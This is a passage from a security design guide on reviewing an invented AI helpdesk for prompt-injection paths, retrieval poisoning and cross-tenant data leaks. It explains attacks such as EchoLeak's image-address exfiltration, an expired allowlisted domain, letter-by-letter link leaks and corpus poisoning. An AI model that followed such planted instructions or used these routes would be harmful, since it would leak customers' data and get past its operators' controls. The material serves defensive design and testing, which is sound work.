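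Reviewing each change separately would miss five of the 11 new paths, because those five exist only when the changes are combined. For example, the path from an old email to a refund needs the emails from change (a) and the refund tool from change (c). The other six paths appear when a single change is added to version 1. The old emails create one, from an old email to a draft. The new actions create two, from the ticket to a reply and from the ticket to a refund, and memory creates three. The shared index, change (b), adds no source or sink, but it can put other tenants' data within reach of every path, which the next section covers.

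The order lookup may add another source. If customers can write in the order record's notes field, their text enters the context whenever the assistant looks up an order. That would make four sources and 16 paths, 15 of them new. This field does not appear in the proposal, so the reviewer will find it only by asking who can write to each field the lookup returns.

The number of attack paths depends on how the reviewer divides the system. A reviewer who lists attachments separately from emails also gets 16 paths, without any change in the product. Counts are therefore comparable only if the reviewer divides the system the same way before and after the design change. They also don't measure severity, since a spoiled draft and a leaked address each count as one path.

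Attack paths can also connect over time. Text from today's ticket may go into memory and influence a refund next month. Dehghantanha and Homayoun separate goals that give an attacker more leverage from goals that do the damage, and a memory write usually belongs in the first group. In version 2, an attacker can influence a later refund without the memory tool, because today's ticket becomes a past email as soon as the system indexes it.

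### Which control interrupts the most paths

Dehghantanha and Homayoun draw attacks as a graph in which each arrow carries the attacker's technique and its precondition, and they mark the arrows that a defence could cut. For the invented helpdesk, a reviewer can compare the candidates by counting:

| Control | Paths affected, out of 12 | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Check every action in the program that runs the tools | 9 narrowed | Some legitimate actions fail the check |
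| Leave out long-term memory | 6 removed | The assistant doesn't recognise returning customers |
| Keep old emails out of the search | 4 removed | Replies take less account of history |
| Have staff read every reply again | 3 removed | Staff time on 12,000 tickets a month |
| Leave out the refund tool | 3 removed | Staff issue refunds themselves |

The check in the tool program covers the most paths, but only if the developers route replies, refunds and memory writes through that program. Each of these actions can be triggered from three sources, which makes nine paths. If the mail connection bypasses the program, the check covers six. The program might, for instance, allow replies only to the person who wrote the ticket. This rule would narrow the reply path but not close it, because the attacker may be the person who wrote the ticket.

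Among the controls that remove paths completely, leaving out memory removes the most. Memory is a source with four outgoing paths and a sink with three incoming ones. The path from memory back to memory is in both groups, so the total is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6. Based on this count, the team should build the check first and postpone memory. The team would still get automatic replies and refunds, with half as many paths to defend.

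### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A full table becomes unwieldy in a system with thirty tools. Two shorter tests look for dangerous combinations of abilities instead.

Simon Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily trick a system with all three into sending out the private data. Besides email, the data can leave through a web request, an image that loads from another server or a link that a user clicks, because the address can contain stolen text.

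Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test. Its three properties are:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session, meaning one run of work with a fresh context. If it needs all three, Meta says it should not operate autonomously and should at least require a person's approval or another reliable form of validation.

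Version 1 of the invented helpdesk has only [A], if its help articles contain nothing confidential. Version 2 has all three properties on the tickets it answers without staff. Meta's advice for a similar email assistant suggests removing any one of them. A helpdesk can't remove [A] by reading messages only from trusted senders, because its customers are strangers. Removing [B] is more practical, because the assistant could answer general questions, such as how to return shoes, from help articles without access to orders or old emails. Removing [C] would mean going back to drafting replies for staff on the other tickets. The team could use both arrangements, depending on the ticket, but automatic refunds would still need all three properties and therefore some form of validation.

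The trifecta covers data theft but not other harms, such as a stranger talking the assistant into an undeserved refund. The Rule of Two covers that case because a refund changes state, but it permits an assistant without private data to combine untrusted input with the ability to change state. Willison (simonw, 2025) points out in *New prompt injection papers* that this pair can still be harmful. For example, an assistant that reads public product reviews and updates the shop's public help page may have no private data, but a reviewer could make it publish a false returns address. Meta's original diagram labelled this pair safe. Meta has since changed the label and now states that satisfying the rule is not enough by itself.

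Reviewing each session separately can also miss attacks that pass through memory. For example, one session might read a stranger's email and save a memory, and a later session might read that memory, look up orders and send a reply. A reviewer who treats the memory as the company's own data will find only two properties in the later session, access to private data and the ability to send messages. But the memory still contains the stranger's text, so it must count as untrusted input, which is the third property.

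Both tests give yes-or-no answers, so access to one order and access to every order both count as [B], although the damage differs enormously. Human approval, which Meta accepts as a remedy, is also weaker than it sounds. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, objects that it shifts the burden to the user. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* quotes supporting figures from a study published by Anthropic. Among 1,053 paid testers of a coding assistant, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command slipped into one of their approval prompts. Approving commands during a coding session differs from reading a customer's email, but an employee with forty drafts to send may not be much more attentive.

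### EchoLeak, boundary by boundary

Neither test is of much use if the reviewer overlooks a sink. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, shows how this can happen. Copilot answers questions from an employee's emails and files. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists the case, CVE-2025-32711, as proof of "zero-click" data theft, which means that the victim did not have to click anything. The attack crossed five boundaries:

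1. **From outside into the mailbox.** The attacker sent the employee an email. Anyone can do this, and blocking it would defeat the purpose of email.
2. **From the mailbox into the context.** When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the search retrieved the stranger's email along with internal material.
3. **From data to instruction.** A filter should have stopped planted instructions, but these read like a message to a human colleague. The model followed them.
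4. **From the model to the screen.** The answer contained an image address with internal data in it. Copilot normally removed external links but missed one way of writing them.
5. **From the screen to the internet.** The browser loaded the image automatically. It accepted only approved sites, but an approved Microsoft service could pass the request on to the attacker.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected. Two of the failed protections, the link removal and the list of approved sites, were ordinary code, so a boundary enforced outside the model can also fail if it is implemented incorrectly.

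Copilot could leak data through what it displayed on screen, without a tool for sending messages. A reviewer who listed only its tools would have concluded that it could not communicate externally. Willison describes a similar 2025 flaw in Salesforce's assistant, where the attacker's instructions arrived through a public contact form and the data left in an image address. Salesforce restricted images to trusted sites, but one domain on the list had expired, and the researchers registered it. In May 2026, Willison reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails to its own user without approval, and that images in those emails could leak data when the user opened the messages. According to Invicti, the 2026 OWASP list of risks, discussed below, now explicitly covers displays that fetch links automatically.

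This could affect the oldest sink in the invented helpdesk. If the staff screen loads remote images in drafts, opening a draft sends a request to whoever controls the image address before the employee can judge the draft. The reviewer should then either add the image request as a fifth sink, which creates three more paths, or have the team display drafts without remote content. The second option takes little work, and probably nobody would miss the images.

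### Planting documents in the collection

Change (a) lets any shopper add to the collection the assistant searches, which makes corpus poisoning possible. In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants documents so that the system retrieves them for certain questions and gives the answer the attacker wants.

A planted document must rank high enough for the search to return it, and it must then influence the model. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, describes the search as returning the *k* documents most similar to the question. With *k* = 5, a planted document only needs to be more similar than the fifth-best genuine one. If that one scores 0.71, the search will return a planted document that scores 0.72. Lower-scoring documents don't affect the result, so a few planted texts can be enough even in a collection of millions.

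The best-known experiment, *PoisonedRAG* by Zou and colleagues (2024), used this fact. The researchers chose target questions and false answers, then wrote passages in two parts, one to get the passage retrieved and the other to produce the false answer. With five such passages per question in a collection of millions, they obtained the false answer about 90% of the time. This shows that the attack can work, but the success rate is a poor estimate for a helpdesk in 2026 because the models tested are now several generations old and the questions were about general knowledge.

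Later work varies mainly in what the attacker knows. Tran and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the inner workings of the search model, those who can only submit text to it and see the embeddings, and those who can only observe the system from outside. Even the last group can attack, for example by using natural-looking documents with signs of authority. The survey also reports leaks of retrieved documents in up to 94% of attempts, but in that experiment the attacker had tampered with the model during fine-tuning. For a helpdesk that buys its model from a large provider, that risk comes through the supply chain rather than customers' emails.

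Shoppers already know what other shoppers will ask, an advantage that the experiments had to construct. An email asking where a parcel is will probably be closer to the next such question than the help article that answers it. But thousands of genuine emails ask the same thing and compete for the same five places. Only a test on the actual index can show which effect is stronger.

A poisoned document may contain no instructions. If it only states that the shop has a new returns address, a filter that looks for suspicious commands won't catch it. Two restrictions in ordinary code would help more. The first is to retrieve old emails only for the customer who wrote them, so that a shopper can no longer plant text in other people's tickets. The four paths from old emails remain, but the label changes from "anyone who has ever written to the shop" to "this customer". This restriction relies on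 the system knowing who the customer is, which a sender's address alone doesn't prove. The second is to search only help articles for facts about the shop, such as addresses and return periods.

### Using the OWASP lists to find what is missing

The table of paths contains only sources and sinks that someone thought of. Published lists of risks can help reviewers find others. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, maintains two relevant lists. In December 2025 it released a separate Top 10 for agents (OWASP, 2025), and in August 2026 it published the current Top 10 for applications built on language models (OWASP, 2026). The project leads, quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), say a risk belongs on the agentic list once the model has tools it can call, memory between sessions and consequences downstream. Reviewers of version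 2 of the invented helpdesk need both lists.

According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), the August list arranges its risks in three rings: entry points, amplifiers and impacts. They correspond roughly to the start, middle and end of an attack path, which makes the list easy to use with the drawing:

| Ring | Risks, with their rank | Question for the invented version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points | Prompt injection (1), supply chain (4), data and model poisoning (5) | Who supplies the model that computes the embeddings, and who can write to the index? |
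| Amplifiers | Excessive agency (3), hidden context exposure (8), vector and embedding weaknesses (9), improper output handling (10) | Does the system prompt contain secrets, and does any screen load remote content? |
| Impacts | Sensitive information disclosure (2), unbounded consumption (6), misinformation (7) | Can one email cause hundreds of model calls, and who pays for a wrong promise? |

The bottom row shows two risks missing from the table of paths. The first is the bill for running the model. In a ReversingLabs post, Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security warns that one request to an agent can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, and recommends limiting steps and tool calls as well as requests. For the helpdesk, cost would be another sink. The second risk is a wrong answer that no attacker caused. For example, an automatic reply could promise a refund that the shop's rules don't allow,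 even though no hostile text entered the context.

The reviewer can draw further questions from OWASP's agentic list. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises entries on hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities, compromised suppliers and unexpected code execution. The reviewer can dismiss code execution for version 2 because the assistant has no tool that runs code. The reviewer should record the absence of such a tool as an assumption, since a future release might add a calculator or report generator that runs code.

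Teams also use the ranking to set priorities, so it matters how OWASP produced it. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for classifiers to sort them by risk, ReversingLabs reports. Practitioners' votes counted for 75% of the final ranking and the incidents for 25%. Project leaders said that one noisy year of data should be able to move an entry by a tier but not overturn practitioners' judgement.

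Excessive agency ranked similarly in the vote and the incident data, and it rose from sixth place to third. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, and it ended up seventh, two places higher than before. The gap was even larger for prompt injection, which stayed first because of the vote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

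OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work hard to block injections, so few successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, but the incident data would look the same if few attackers had tried yet, or if victims did not notice that an instruction in an old email caused a leak. A reviewer can reasonably use the list to find threats, but its order is weak evidence of how likely each one is in a particular product.

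### Better models or limits outside the model

A product manager may reasonably ask why the team should defend twelve paths if the newest models hardly ever follow planted instructions. The case for relying on the model has become much stronger in 2026.

In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in most plans for its coding assistant, Claude Code. The mode replaces most approval prompts with automatic checks. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models.

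As with the 129 browser scenarios in the first section, zero successes do not rule out a real failure rate, which could be up to about 0.4% if the 720 attempts were independent. Attempts within a scenario are probably alike, and if only the 72 scenarios were independent, the rate could be up to about 4%. Willison would like to see more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any such mode could stop an attack that uses ordinary-looking setup instructions to get the assistant to install a malicious package. The tests covered coding assistants with auto mode switched on, so the result may not hold for a helpdesk that uses the same model without those checks.

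The July figures from Anthropic's system card, given in the first section, allow a rough calculation for a helpdesk. If an attacker sends 200 emails, a small number among 60,000 tickets a month, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(200/15), where *p* is the system card's figure for success within 15 attempts. That is about 24% against Claude Opus 5, 53% against Opus 4.8 and 95% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These aren't forecasts, because the scenarios differ from a helpdesk and real attempts are not independent. They show that a tenfold better model helps a great deal, but that a determined attacker may still get through.

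Filters have the same weakness. Willison complains that vendors advertise products that catch "95% of attacks", which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of 14 independent attempts succeeds is better than even. Tests with a fixed set of known attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In a study cited by SC Media, people who adapted their methods got past all 12 defences.

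It is less clear how many attackers are trying. The same SC Media article, written by an employee of the security company Sophos, summarises a study that Google published in April 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found planted instructions that ranged from pranks to attempts to steal data. Malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The article gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very low level, and the figure measures planted instructions rather than successful attacks. The author calls the threat "still mostly theory", meaning that the best-known cases are demonstrations by researchers. The study gives a helpdesk reason to expect planted instructions in customers' emails eventually, but does not estimate how many.

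Supporters of limits outside the model argue that a team doesn't have to know any of these rates, because even a fooled model can't reveal data it can't access. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, is one such limit. It restricts the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT but doesn't try to keep planted instructions from reaching the model. Willison approves because the restrictions are deterministic and don't depend on the decisions of an AI system that an attacker could subvert. He adds that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings offer weaker protection.

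Such limits have also failed, as in EchoLeak and Anthropic's web tool for Claude. The tool could open only addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, with an exception for links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic fixed this by removing the exception. A person can find and correct the mistake in a rule like this, and that route then stays closed unless someone changes the rule. With a model, a team can only measure whether attacks succeed less often than before.

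Tight restrictions can also stop an agent from being useful. The SC Media article reports that pilot projects have failed for this reason, and that no mainstream agent product has adopted the designs that separate planning from untrusted data. In the ReversingLabs post, Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, argues that an agent behaves a little differently in every run, so nobody can approve its behaviour in advance. He thinks teams should invest in detecting and correcting failures quickly instead of adding more gates. This approach works for mistakes a team can undo, such as a wrong category on a ticket, but it works poorly when a reply discloses a customer's address, because the team cannot undo the disclosure.

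The evidence supports using both a better model and limits outside the model. A better model lowers the frequency of attacks on every path, including paths the reviewer overlooked. Only a limit outside the model can justify removing a path from the list. In the delta review, the team can therefore mark a path as closed if ordinary code blocks it whatever the model outputs, as narrowed if code restricts what an attacker can gain, and as open otherwise, with the latest test result and its date.

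## Checking that customers' data stays separate

The shared index, change (b) in the invented helpdesk, determines whose data each of the 12 attack paths can reach. With it, one faulty query could expose the old emails of customers from 400 shops. An ordinary question about a late parcel would be enough to cause this, even without an attacker.

*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) calls the mismatch between similarity and access rights the relevance-authorization gap. For example, two shoe shops are likely to have similar documents about returns, so the best match for one shop's question may well be the other shop's document.

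Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, tested their own framework with three made-up tenants (finance, engineering and legal) that had 100 documents each. They ran 300 questions in which a user from one tenant asked about another tenant's documents. Without an access check, 98–100% of the questions returned at least one passage the user had no right to see. With the check, none did. Ordinary questions would leak less often, because they don't all target other tenants' documents. In a second test, with artificial embeddings that made the tenants' documents very similar, 52% of queries leaked without the check.

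An attacker can extract other tenants' data without knowing what they have stored. Tran and colleagues describe an attack that combines random snippets of web text with an instruction to repeat whatever the search returned. A later version uses each leaked passage to write the next question, gradually extracting more of the collection.

### Where tenants can meet

The index is only one of the places where one tenant's data can reach another tenant. For each place that a change touches, the reviewer asks the question in the last column.

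| Place | What tenants may share there | Question for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Stored chunks and their embeddings | Which tenants' chunks can one search reach? |
| Metadata filter | The code that adds the tenant condition | What does a search return if the condition is missing? |
| Reranker, a second model that sorts the results again | Candidate passages | Does it receive other tenants' passages before the filter removes them? |
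| Semantic cache, which reuses answers for similar questions | Finished answers | Can one tenant's answer match another tenant's question? |
| Prompt cache at the model provider | Processed beginnings of prompts | Who shares it, and can a tenant measure response times? |
| Tool server | Connections, credentials and saved results | Does every call carry a tenant, and what checks it? |
| Traces | Prompts, retrieved text and tool results | Who can search them, and across which tenants? |
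| Evaluation sets | Real tickets copied into tests | Whose tickets are these, and where else do people use them? |
| Fine-tuned model | Weights trained on tenants' texts | Whose texts were in the training data, and which tenants use the model? |

Evaluation sets are easy to miss because they sit outside the running product. For example, a developer might copy fifty difficult tickets into a test file. Months later, a colleague looking for good examples pastes three of them into the system prompt, which puts data about one shop's customers into every tenant's context.

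Once fine-tuning on one tenant's emails has changed a model's weights, no query filter can exclude what the model learned from them. Arceo and Narsing say that their design controls what enters the context, not what the model retains from training. A separate model for each tenant would solve this, but they consider that impractical at scale. The invented helpdesk can avoid the problem by not training a shared model on customers' emails.

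### Separate indexes, a shared index, or both

| Layout | Isolation | Cost | What one coding error exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index per tenant | A search opens one tenant's data | Grows with the number of tenants, including idle ones | Usually one other tenant's data, when the code opens the wrong index |
| Shared index with a filter | Depends on a condition in every query | Grows with the amount of data and use | Up to all 400 tenants' data, when one query lacks the condition |
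| Mixed | Differs between the parts | In between, plus two kinds of search code to maintain | Everything in the shared part, or one tenant's data in the separate part |

The first two layouts also differ in what happens when a developer forgets to specify the tenant. With separate indexes, the program has no index to open and reports an error. With a shared index, the search returns results from every tenant. These results may even look better than usual, because the search had more documents to choose from, so the developer's tests pass.

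A team can make a shared index fail safely too. It can route all searches through one function that won't run without a tenant. It's better to have the database enforce the condition itself, so that a query written elsewhere can't skip it. Arceo and Narsing's framework checks at three points: when a request arrives, when the system chooses which store to open, and when it reads from storage.

Separate indexes may offer less protection than they seem to. If one credential opens all 400, anyone who steals it can read the data in every index. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) therefore has separate measures for leaked vector-database credentials and for leaks through shared logs, both of which bypass the model.

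*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of tool-connection security, reports that Amazon's guidance accepts either separate indexes or filters on a tenant's namespace. The usual argument for sharing an index is cost. Arceo and Narsing object that a separate stack for each tenant makes costs rise with the number of tenants instead of with use, but they mean the whole stack, including model servers. 400 small indexes in one database cost far less than 400 model servers. The average tenant of the invented helpdesk has 150 tickets a month, or about 9,000 in five years, which is few enough for a program to compare them all with a question without an approximate index.

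Mixed designs often give large or sensitive customers their own index and put everyone else in a shared one. For version 2, dividing by type of data makes more sense. Published help articles can go into the shared index, while old emails stay in 400 separate ones. If someone then forgets the filter, a customer may get another shop's returns policy, which is a bad answer but doesn't disclose anybody's address.

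### Filtering before or after the search

Arceo and Narsing write the condition for a permitted result as

relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit.

To be retrieved, document *d* must be similar enough to question *q*, and policy *P* must allow user *u* to read it. The order of these two checks matters a great deal in most searches, which return a fixed number of best matches. It would make no difference if they returned every document above a similarity threshold.

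Suppose all 400 tenants have the same number of chunks in the index, and relevance is independent of tenant. The 20 best matches will contain on average 20 × 1/400 = 0.05 chunks from the right tenant. If the program then discards other tenants' chunks, about 95% of searches will return nothing, since (399/400)^20 ≈ 0.95. To keep five chunks on average, it would have to fetch 2,000, of which 1,995 would be other companies' text.

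Real tenants differ in size, and a shop's own product names help its documents rank higher. A shop that sells something unusual would do better than this estimate, and a small shoe shop among thirty others might do worse. Arceo and Narsing measured the effect with a database that could filter only after the search. They fetched five times as many results as they needed and calculated recall, here the share of relevant passages that appeared in the final five:

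| Chunks in the collection | Recall |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

No data leaked in these tests, so filtering afterwards can keep tenants apart if the filter always runs. It is still the weaker design for security. Other tenants' text is already inside the program when the filter starts, and a reranker, log or cache placed before the filter will receive it. Developers may also respond to the empty results by fetching far more text or adding a fallback that skips the filter when nothing is left. Tenants can also harm each other without reading any data, since a shop that uploads hundreds of documents resembling common questions could push everyone else's documents out of the first 20 results.

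If the database filters by tenant before the search, it searches only the right tenant's chunks, so other tenants' documents can't displace them from the results. Arceo and Narsing recommend a database that supports this, but their framework also filters after the search in case the first filter fails. The second filter is worth copying because it adds little delay. The whole access check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took 3–7 seconds to answer.

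A database may accept the tenant condition in a query but apply it only after an approximate search has chosen candidates. The team should therefore measure recall for its smallest tenant before trusting the product description.

### Where the tenant identifier comes from

Suppose the developers of the invented helpdesk give the model a search tool with two arguments, a question and a tenant. The tool works in every demonstration because the system prompt contains the right tenant. Then a stranger sends an email asking the assistant to search another shop's data, and the model enters that shop as the tenant. The filter works as designed, but it limits the search to the wrong shop's data.

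The tool should take only the question as an argument. The program that runs the tool adds the tenant from the authenticated session. If the model's output contains a tenant anyway, the program rejects the call.

Arceo and Narsing tested this separation with 90 prompt injections, including false claims of authority and requests for debugging information. Without the access check, 62–80% of the injections retrieved another tenant's data, mostly because the search would have returned it even without an injection. None did when the check was on. The tests used GPT-4o mini, an old model, but the result hardly depends on the model because the database never returned the forbidden documents with the check on.

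Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports the same advice from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", so the system should restrict the query to the user's permissions and filter the results before they enter the context.

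The check also has to run on the server. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, a check in the client software stopped every leak too, but only when the client ran as intended. A modified client can call the unprotected search directly.

The rule needs some interpretation in the invented helpdesk, because nobody logs in before an automatic reply. A run starts with an incoming email, and the tenant is the shop whose mailbox received it, according to the mail server. The "To" line in the message is not reliable, because the sender writes it. The system then has to pass the tenant's identity along with the job through every queue, retry and tool call. Developers are most likely to lose it in background work, since a nightly indexing job has no user and often runs with access to everything.

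### Permissions within one tenant

People within the same tenant can also have different access rights. In the shoe shop example, the owner may keep correspondence about a lawsuit that a weekend temp isn't supposed to read. Rittenhouse and Johnson's rule is that an assistant acting for a person shouldn't be able to open any record that the person can't open in the normal application.

The shopper reads automatic replies, so the assistant should search with the shopper's permissions when writing them. These are narrower than any employee's and cover little more than the help articles and the shopper's own correspondence. An employee reads drafts, but the text is meant for the shopper, so the assistant should write them using only material that both may see. Notes that only staff may read can appear beside the draft.

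Checking permissions in the original system for every chunk in an index would be slow, so many systems copy the access list into the index when they import a document. That copy becomes outdated when someone's access changes. Arceo and Narsing assume that a document's ownership label never changes after import. That is reasonable for tenants, since documents rarely move between companies, but employees' access changes often because people change jobs. If the lists are refreshed at 2 a.m. each day and an employee loses access at 9 a.m., the assistant can keep showing them the documents for another 17 hours. If the refresh job fails and nobody notices, this could continue for weeks.

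Deleted documents cause the same problem. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which Microsoft 365 Copilot revealed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

A two-stage check avoids most of this at a moderate cost:

1. The search uses the copied list to exclude most forbidden chunks quickly.
2. The program asks the original system, in one request, whether this person may still read the few chunks that remain.
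3. It drops any chunk for which the answer is no, or for which no answer arrives.

Errors in the copied list can then only deny access wrongly. Someone who has just gained access may have to wait for the next refresh, which is annoying but harmless. The program should fetch a few spare chunks so the model still has enough text when the check removes some. In Arceo and Narsing's setup, a round trip to the authentication server took about 14 milliseconds. A mail service or a customer database could be much slower, and its rate limits may matter more than the delay. The check also doesn't cover text the system has already copied into a memory or a saved answer.

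### Caches that tenants share

A semantic cache stores each answer with the embedding of its question. When a later question is similar enough, the system saves money by returning the stored answer instead of running the model. This can leak one customer's data to another without any attack. If two customers ask "Where is my parcel?", the second may get the first one's delivery address.

An attacker can also send a question designed to produce a harmful answer, which the system then stores for other users. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) argues that this is worse than poisoning the documents in a search, because the stored answer goes directly to the next user. The model reads a poisoned document together with others and may ignore it.

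The simplest remedy in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) is to add the user to the cache key. The system then reuses answer *i* only if *u*ᵢ = *u* and sim(*k*, *k*ᵢ) ≥ τ, where *u* is the user, *k* is the question's embedding and τ is the similarity threshold. Nobody receives an answer that was made for someone else, but fewer questions match, so the system runs the model more often. In the invented helpdesk, a shopper seldom asks the same thing twice, so the cache would be nearly useless. A cache for each tenant, limited to general questions, would have some matches, but with 150 tickets a month per tenant, the savings would probably not justify another place to check that customers' data stays separate.

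*Similarity Is Not Validity* instead proposes a detector for poisoned cache entries. With one embedding model, it blocked 82.0–98.2% of poisoned entries while wrongly flagging 5% of legitimate ones, and it reduced the success rate of the hardest type of attack from 30.0% to 0.6%. The detector may be worthwhile where many users have to share answers. Between tenants, a condition in the cache key stops poisoned entries from spreading, without missing any or flagging legitimate ones.

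A model provider's prompt cache saves the model's intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same tokens. The model still writes a new answer, so the cache doesn't pass text from one customer to another. But a reused beginning is faster to process, so someone who measures response times may be able to tell that another customer recently sent the same text.

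Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They sent a random prompt of 5,000 tokens from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another and measured how long the first token of the response took to arrive. They compared 250 such times with 250 times for entirely new prompts, and reported caching only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. They found caching at eight providers. At seven of these, unrelated customers shared a cache for at least one model. OpenAI shared the cache for an embedding model among all customers, but shared the cache for its chat model GPT-4o mini only within an organisation. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the problem.

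The audit is two years old, so a team should look up its provider's current rules. The audit detected caching but did not show that one account could read another's prompt, since the second account already knew 4,750 of the 5,000 tokens. However, *Systematization of Knowledge* describes other experiments that recovered large portions of other users' queries from shared caches.

Sharing a cache within an organisation is mostly safe for a company that uses the model itself. But the model provider treats a helpdesk provider as a single organisation, so the helpdesk provider's 400 tenants may all share one cache. In the invented product, tenants could hardly exploit this, because emails pass through queues that blur the timing and tenants don't control how the prompt begins. That would change if the team added live chat with instructions written by each tenant. The team could then start every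 prompt with a secret random string for the tenant, so that no two tenants' prompts begin alike, but it would lose the discount on the instructions that all tenants have in common.

### The Asana flaw of June 2025

On 1 May 2025, the project-management software company Asana released a server that let customers connect AI assistants to their Asana data. The server used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to tools. On 4 June, Asana discovered a bug and took the server offline. According to Asana's notice to customers, quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), the bug could have exposed information from one company's account "to other Asana MCP users".

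The bug had apparently been there for 34 days, since the release. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the status messages, shows that Asana first described the outage as maintenance and mentioned a bug on 16 June. It notified customers the same day and restored the service on 17 June. Asana said that nobody had hacked it, and UpGuard reports no sign that users viewed other companies' data. According to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025), Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected.

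The notice, as UpGuard quotes it, doesn't give the technical cause. In SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), one editor writes of a logic flaw and another of incomplete access control, but both are outsiders, so a reviewer can't learn from the case which check was missing. The case does suggest where to look, because the new server was a second route to data that customers already reached through the ordinary application. The order lookup in version 2 is also a second route. The shop's own order page checks who is asking, and the lookup must either use the same code or repeat the check.

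To clean up, Asana asked customers to review what they had obtained through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. It also offered them logs and reset every connection, so users had to reconnect by hand. A helpdesk that had emailed the data to shoppers couldn't realistically ask them all to delete it. The helpdesk could supply useful logs only if each trace recorded which tenant asked and which tenant owned every retrieved chunk, so the reviewer should check for both fields before release.

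Asana says that, in the current version of the server, a connection has no permissions beyond those of the user who authorised it, and its access tokens don't work with the standard Asana interface. The next section covers whose identity a tool should use.

### Testing with marker documents

A marker document is a harmless text that exists in only one tenant's data. It contains a random code and an invented fact, such as a returns address for a boot that nobody sells. A program can search for the code, and the fact helps to catch an answer that paraphrases the document and omits the code. The test has three steps:

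1. Plant a marker in every tenant's data, with the same imaginary boot but a different code and address. Do this for each kind of content, including help articles, emails, attachments, orders and memories.
2. Ask about the boot as the marker's owner. The right marker has to come back. If it doesn't, the system may not have indexed the document, and a later result of "no leak" means nothing.
3. Ask again as another tenant, and look for foreign codes in the search results, the context, the tool results and the reply.

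Checking only the reply can miss a leak, because a model can receive another tenant's text without mentioning it. Published leakage rates are based on different definitions of a leak. Arceo and Narsing count one whenever the search returns a forbidden chunk, while *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* counts information that the system discloses. Counting forbidden chunks is better for a design review, because a later model might reveal text that the current one left out.

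With 400 tenants there are 400 × 399 = 159,600 ordered pairs to check, because A reading B's data is a different fault from B reading A's. For the search alone, 400 questions can cover all of them, one run as each tenant. A search run as tenant A should return A's marker and no other. Every marker answers the question about the boot almost equally well, so if A can wrongly see just one other tenant's marker, it will also rank near the top. If the filter is missing, other tenants' markers will fill the results. This shortcut works only if the filter runs before the search. Otherwise the 20 results are drawn from all 400 markers, and any particular marker appears only about one time in twenty.

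Tests of the whole system, with model calls and tools, cost more, so the team has to sample pairs of tenants. It can put the tenants in random order and have each one ask for the next one's marker, with the last asking for the first's. With 400 tenants, this takes 400 tests, and every tenant appears once as reader and once as owner. If a mistake in one tenant's settings opens its data to everyone, the tests are sure to include a pair it affects. A random sample of 400 pairs would miss the mistake 37% of the time, because it affects only 399 pairs, or one in 400. Using a new order for each release gradually covers more pairs.

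A fault that affects only one pair would still go undetected nearly every time. The team should therefore add pairs that are more likely to fail, such as tenants that have merged, tenants that moved between indexes, and tenants with similar identifiers. If the code compares only the beginning of an identifier, "shop-1" can read the data of "shop-12".

Mistakes in shared code usually affect all pairs alike, so it is more important to cover every code path than every pair. For version 2, the full list would be:

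- drafts, automatic replies and the staff's own search box;
- order lookups and refunds;
- reading and writing memories;
- indexing new emails and rebuilding the index;
- retries and fallbacks after an error;
- cached answers, if the team adds a cache;
- searches in traces and exports to evaluation sets.

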